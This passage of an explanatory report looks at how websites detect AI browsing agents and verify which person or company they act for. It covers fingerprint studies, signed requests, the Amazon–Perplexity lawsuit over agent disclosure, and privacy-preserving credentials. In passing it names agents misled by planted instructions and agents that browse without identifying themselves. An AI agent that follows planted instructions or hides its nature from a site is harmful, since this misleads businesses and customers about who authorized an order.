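A website can also ignore the name and examine the visitor's browser and behavior. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. Seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, made about 1,000 visits each. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers.

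The website recorded technical details of each browser, such as screen size and fonts, and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. The researchers used 80% of the visits to train a program to identify each visitor as one of seven agents or a human, and tested it on the rest. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of the program's labels that were right with the share of each group's members it found. A perfect score is 1.

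| Evidence used | Tasks seen in training | A task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser details | 0.82 | – |
| Behavior | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The last column is more relevant to Borea, because a license renewal wasn't among the tasks. Combining the two kinds of evidence still worked well there, though perhaps partly because the same test machines appeared in training and testing. Wang and colleagues note that the browser details of agents running on a local computer largely reflected the computer. Their program also assigned every visitor to one of the eight groups, so it couldn't identify an agent that wasn't in its training data.

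How often a detector's flags are wrong also depends on the mix of visitors. The study had about 13 agent visits for every human one, whereas DataDome reports that agents made up 9.75% of one customer's traffic. Suppose 100 of Borea's next 1,000 visitors are agents, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 3% of the people. It would flag 27 human customers, more than a fifth of all the visitors it flagged.

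Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's two free controls against AI bots. Only one of the seven agents, Meta's Manus, could not complete the tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's public directory of bots, and the researchers think Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself. The comparison favors FP-Agent, which had been trained on all seven agents, and it doesn't cover Cloudflare's paid products. The result still suggests that blocking bots by name mainly stops agents that identify themselves.

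In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,383 visits by people, six agents and six older automation tools. They used only what a website can learn from a single visit, without studying behavior. By combining details of the network connection, the request headers and the browser, they could distinguish all six agents from people and from each other. However, the human visits all came from the researchers' own two computers, so they represent little of the variety among real customers.

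In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) tried to distinguish agents from simple scripts, which can flood a website at almost no cost, by giving visitors a long passage and a question that requires understanding it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of these challenges correctly. Xu and Li also recorded 720 shopping visits by twelve people and by several agents and scripts. Four classifiers identified the type of visitor with an average accuracy of 95.8% on tasks absent from their training data.

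Xu and Li point out that a script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so a valid signature doesn't show that a language model took part. This matters to a website that wants to reserve its capacity for agents, but less to Borea, which can accept an order from a script as long as Acme authorized it.

### Why behavior doesn't identify the principal

Suppose Borea could recognize the third firm's purchasing agent with certainty. The same software works for Acme and Corvo, and it would also work for an impostor who opened an account with the third firm. If it types and scrolls in the same way for all of them, its behavior doesn't help Borea decide between them. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

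odds after = odds before × P(behavior | Acme sent it) ÷ P(behavior | an impostor sent it)

When the two probabilities are equal, the odds don't change, however accurately Borea has identified the software.

An agent on Dana's own computer is a partial exception. Fayolle and colleagues found that such agents use their user's internet address. Borea might also recognize the computer from earlier visits. Either would be some evidence that the request came from Dana's computer, but not that Dana wanted the order, because an agent misled by a planted instruction would use the same computer. Agents that run in the cloud don't provide even this evidence, since Borea sees only the operator's machines.

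Recognizing an agent by its behavior could still help when it uses a lent password. If Borea could tell that software had placed the order, it could ask Dana to confirm before shipping.

### Sites and operators that support signed requests

Cloudflare has published a weekly count of websites that support standards for agents since April 2026. It starts with the 200,000 most visited domains and leaves out those where the standards wouldn't make sense. Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, say that the scan looks for Web Bot Auth key directories, the files in which operators publish their public keys. Their first results give no figure for these directories. LLMBase's *Agent Standards*, a copy of Cloudflare's data from October 12, 2026, doesn't list them either:

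| File on the website | First results | October 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for crawlers (robots.txt) | 78% of sites | 90,723 sites |
| Addresses of an OAuth authorization server | – | 7,079 |
| Which authorization server protects a service | – | 3,099 |
| Description of an MCP server | Fewer than 15 sites, together with API catalogs | 554 |
| Catalog of programming interfaces (APIs) | Fewer than 15 sites, together with MCP descriptions | 672 |
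| Keys for signed requests | No figure | Not listed |

If about 78% of the sites still had a robots.txt file in October, the scan covered roughly 116,000 sites. About 6% of the scanned sites published the addresses of an OAuth server, and about 3% identified the server that agents should ask for access. These files show that a site has prepared for OAuth, but they don't show whether any agent has presented a token naming its principal.

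A count of key directories wouldn't show how many websites check signatures. Only operators that sign requests need a directory, as Jesus and Morrison note, and a website that verifies signatures doesn't have to publish anything. Public DMARC records similarly don't show what receivers do with forged emails. One directory could also represent either a single small crawler or every user of ChatGPT.

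Few operators sign their agents' requests so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that only one of its 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, does so. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, a software vendor's guide from late 2026, describes the method as "still niche on the open web", although OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Meta now sign at least some requests. According to Wang and colleagues, four of the seven agents they tested don't use the method: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern.

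### False claims about the principal

No published study counts how often agents claim to act for a person or company that never authorized them. The figures from DataDome and HUMAN cover claims about which operator runs the agent. A detection company can check those claims against a list of the operator's addresses, but there is no public list of what each customer has authorized. A false order that succeeds looks like any other order until the supposed customer disputes the invoice. Most agent requests also make no testable claim about whom the agent acts for.

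Other unknowns include the share of agent requests that carry a signature, how often detectors flag real customers on live websites, and how often agents with genuine authority exceed it.

Suppliers could measure false claims by choosing completed agent orders at random and calling each customer on a number already on file. If all n customers confirm their orders, the supplier can be 95% confident that the true rate of false orders is below about 3/n. With 300 calls, that limit is 1%, which could still mean an average loss of $48 per order on orders of $4,800. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 calls, more than most suppliers could make alone. The calls would also miss false orders that the supplier had refused, and some answers would be wrong, because an employee who regrets an order has a reason to deny placing it.

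## Disputes over whether agents must identify themselves

Borea would know more if every agent had to identify itself. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its user. A central issue in the lawsuit is whether a website can require agents to identify themselves.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Comet includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. When a customer asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon, under the customer's login. Amazon can therefore tell whose account placed an order, but not whether the customer or the Assistant chose the product.

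Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when its AI tool, Comet, was shopping for somebody, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon argued in a public statement that apps that buy things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity answered that Amazon was denying people the right to have an assistant act for them, Customer Experience Dive reported. It also said that login details never left the customer's device and that Amazon mostly wanted to keep showing people advertisements, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

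Neither side's analogy fits well. A delivery app takes orders under its own brand, while a Comet user buys through an existing Amazon account. A human assistant, unlike Comet, doesn't usually send pictures of the shop to another company and wait for instructions.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's agents off Amazon until the case was decided. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. She relied on an earlier case in which Power Ventures, a company that collected Facebook users' data with their permission, was found liable for continuing after Facebook objected. On this view, a customer's permission isn't enough if the website objects. The Ninth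 Circuit, the federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court reasoned that the customer uses this tool to enter Amazon's computers, so Perplexity itself was unlikely to have accessed them. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose customers to criminal liability for using agents.

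The appeals court didn't decide whether an agent has to disclose itself. It noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could count as accessing the site. That could matter to Borea, because the third firm's purchasing agent runs on that firm's machines instead of Dana's, so a court might well treat the firm as the visitor. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments added to McCarthy's article what the ruling means for users. If they are the ones accessing the site, its owner might bring claims against them.

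On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit is now back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on evidence about how Comet works, so new facts about that could change the result.

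Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse assistant the evening before, complaining that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use stored passwords without seeing them. About three weeks after the block, a researcher noticed signatures on some of Muse's requests, though there is no evidence that the block prompted them.

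### The case for identification

A rule that agents must identify themselves could require as little as an "automated" label or as much as the customer's legal name. In between, it could require the operator's name, which an operator signature can supply, or a number that identifies one running copy of an agent.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as single chat sessions. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up information about it. They argue that without identifiers, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident. They consider identifiers most warranted where a system can have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

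Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop and sends Borea 5,000 price requests in an hour. If Borea knows only the operator, it has to accept the load or block all of the operator's customers, including Acme. With an instance identifier, Borea could block only that session and give the operator the identifier to investigate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such identifiers to the process numbers that an operating system uses to stop one faulty program without shutting down the others.

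A session number is not enough to determine liability. Flanagan asks who should pay if an agent books a trip over budget or buys something its user had ruled out. Answering that requires knowing which parties were involved, what authority each had and what each did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) therefore proposes linking each action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) goes further and calls for every AI identity to have a designated human owner who is genuinely accountable for it.

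In common-law countries, a human agent can generally buy something on another's behalf without saying so, but is then personally liable on the contract. The seller doesn't need the principal's name because it can sue the agent. Software can't take on that liability, so an anonymous AI agent is acceptable for a contract only if a person or company is responsible for it in some other way.

Support for these benefits so far comes mostly from argument. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also says that investigators need to know which system acted and under whose authority, but that it is too early to tell whether the proposed frameworks would work at scale.

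### Four objections

**Refusing agents that identify themselves.** A website that can recognize an agent can also refuse it, slow it down or show it worse prices. The tests described earlier gave some sign of this. Three of four large merchants refused an agent that identified itself, and the one agent that Cloudflare's free controls stopped was probably caught because it had given its name. A duty to identify could also hinder investigations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) gives an example in a brief that it and four other organizations filed in support of Perplexity. ProPublica's journalists used a program that imitated an Amazon customer without a Prime membership, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. If the program had been required to announce itself, Amazon could have shown it different results.

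Supporters of disclosure can reply that businesses are usually free to choose whom they deal with, and that hidden agents lead websites to screen visitors by their behavior, which also flags real customers. But if sites regularly refuse agents that identify themselves, operators have a reason to evade a duty to disclose. The duty would work better if sites were also limited in when they could refuse agents. For example, a site might have to let an agent do whatever its user could do by hand, unless the agent caused excessive load or a specific security problem. Research and journalism would need an exemption.

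Identification requirements give power to whoever decides which signatures earn a visitor better treatment. That may be a network that filters traffic for many websites, a card company, or a shop that competes with the agent. Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon's interpretation of the law would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology, according to PPC Land (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation warns in its brief that website owners could also forbid password managers and screen readers. As an example, it cites Facebook's 2020 threat against the developers of a browser that let people customize the site's pages.

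These arguments concern hacking law, but a private list of approved agents could have a similar effect. Signatures help newcomers in one way, because anyone with a domain can publish a key, while small operators struggle to get a reliable range of internet addresses. The danger comes when a few networks control admission to most of the web. Those networks could reduce the danger by publishing their criteria, explaining each refusal and letting individual websites overrule them. Borea can also keep its own list of customers' keys, which would let Acme's order through even if a network had not approved the third firm.

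**Verified agents can misbehave.** Reyzelman's point that a householder can't decide whether to open the door from a visitor's identity alone applies here too. Identification can't stop planted instructions or criminals who sign from new domains, so Borea still needs its other safeguards. Afterwards, identification helps Borea see which orders came from the same source and whom to ask about them. A criminal can prevent this by using each identity only once, unless new identities are expensive or start with very low limits.

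Flanagan worries mainly that different services could link a person's activities through identifiers or other information that agents exchange to establish trust. The person might use an agent because of a disability, be looking for affordable housing, or want to find a new contract without current clients noticing. A permanent number attached to one person's agent could link these facts, whereas a label saying "automated" reveals none of them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers might also use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

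Of the four objections, this one has the best technical answers.

### Proving authority without revealing the person

Suppose Dana's agent deals with Borea and another supplier, Fenwick. If both suppliers receive Dana's email address, they can compare records and link everything her agent has done with either of them.

A pairwise identifier is a different name for the same person at each service. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, already supports them. Acme's server could compute them with a secret key K and the keyed hash used in macaroons:

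- Dana at Borea = HMAC(K, "Dana" ‖ "borea.example")
- Dana at Fenwick = HMAC(K, "Dana" ‖ "fenwick.example")

Borea sees the same string whenever Dana's agent returns, so it can keep a history and block that string after abuse. Borea can't work out Dana's name or Fenwick's string from it. If something goes wrong, Borea sends the string to Acme, which has the key and can find the employee.

The protection disappears if the agent also sends Dana's phone number. It also depends on how many people share an issuer. Borea still knows that the request came from Acme, so if Acme has three people in purchasing, withholding Dana's name does little to conceal who she is. A consumer whose identifier comes from an AI company with millions of customers is much better hidden, but that company learns which services the consumer uses. It can trace a wrongdoer only while it keeps its records.

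Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential reveal some parts of it and keep others back. In the common form, it works like this:

1. Acme writes a credential with separate fields, such as Dana's name, "may renew Borea's license" and a spending limit of $5,000.
2. It adds a long random number, called a salt, to each field and hashes the two together.
3. It signs the list of hashes and gives the agent the signed list, the fields and the salts.
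4. The agent sends Borea the signed list, along with the field about the license and its salt.
5. Borea hashes that field and salt, finds the result in the list and checks Acme's signature.

The salts prevent Borea from guessing the hidden limit. Without them, Borea could hash every whole-dollar limit up to $100,000 in well under a second and see which one matched. Selective disclosure also helps with long delegation chains, because the agent can leave out a field without invalidating Acme's signature. But Borea can't enforce a limit it can't see. Acme could include a less revealing field, such as "may approve this renewal at list price".

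Reusing the credential also lets Borea and Fenwick match it, even if the agent reveals different fields to each, because the signed list is the same each time. Acme can prevent this by issuing a batch of single-use credentials, each with fresh salts and keys. Acme can still trace any credential if it records which employee received it.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the agent can prove that it holds a valid credential from Acme with the right permission without showing the signed list. Each proof looks unrelated to the last, so by default nobody, including Acme, can trace an order to Dana. A designer can make tracing possible by requiring each proof to include Dana's identity, encrypted so that only a chosen party can read it. Everyone's privacy depends on that party keeping the decryption key safe and using it only when it should.

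A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government office, checks each applicant and gives each person only one credential. The holder's software can create a different pseudonym for each service, but it always uses the same pseudonym with the same service. If Borea offers a free trial, it could allow one per pseudonym, so somebody running a thousand agents would still get only one. Borea could also permanently ban a pseudonym without learning whose it was.

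A personhood credential is almost useless for Acme's renewal. It would show that the agent acts for some human, but not that this person works for Acme or may spend its money. Companies can't hold a personhood credential. People can also sell or lend theirs, and a careless issuer could give one person several.

| What the agent presents | What Borea learns | Can Borea and Fenwick link Dana's activity? | Tracing a wrongdoer |
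|---|---|---|---|
| Token with Dana's name | Acme and Dana | Yes | Borea already has a name |
| Pairwise identifier from Acme | Acme, and whether the same employee has returned | Not from the identifier | Acme looks it up |
| Selectively disclosed credential | Acme and the chosen fields | Only if the agent reuses the credential | Acme looks it up, if it kept records |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That Acme gave somebody this permission | Not from the proof | Impossible without a tracing key |
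| Personhood credential | That a real person is involved, and whether that person has returned | Not from the pseudonym | Borea can ban the pseudonym but not name its holder |

Tracing leads to the person who received the credential, but it may have been stolen from them. In every row except the last, Borea still learns that Acme is behind the request, so it can hold Acme responsible even if nobody identifies the employee.

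### When a service needs a name

Borea can decide how much identification to ask for by considering what it would do if a request turned out to be false. It needs a name if it would send an invoice or go to court, but not if it would only refuse the next request.

| Request | What Borea needs |
|---|---|
| Read the public price list | A limit on the number of requests |
| Start a free trial | Proof that this person or company hasn't had one |
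| Buy a small license by card | A valid payment that the cardholder approved |
| Renew Acme's license under an existing contract | Proof of authority over that license, since the contract already names Acme |
| Send license keys to a new address | The same proof, plus confirmation through a contact already on file |
| Sign a three-year contract on credit | The customer's legal name, and proof that the signer can commit it |

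Company credentials are most useful for the last request. Acme can still keep its spending limit private, but it can't use privacy techniques to ask for credit anonymously. The law may also require a seller to check who the buyer is, as it does for some financial services.

Amazon demanded that Comet disclose that software was doing the shopping. It didn't need Comet to identify the customer, who was already logged in and had a payment method. A label and the operator's signature would meet Amazon's demand without revealing anything more about the customer's identity. The courts have yet to rule on the harder question of whether Amazon's terms of service allow it to turn away an agent that has identified itself this way.
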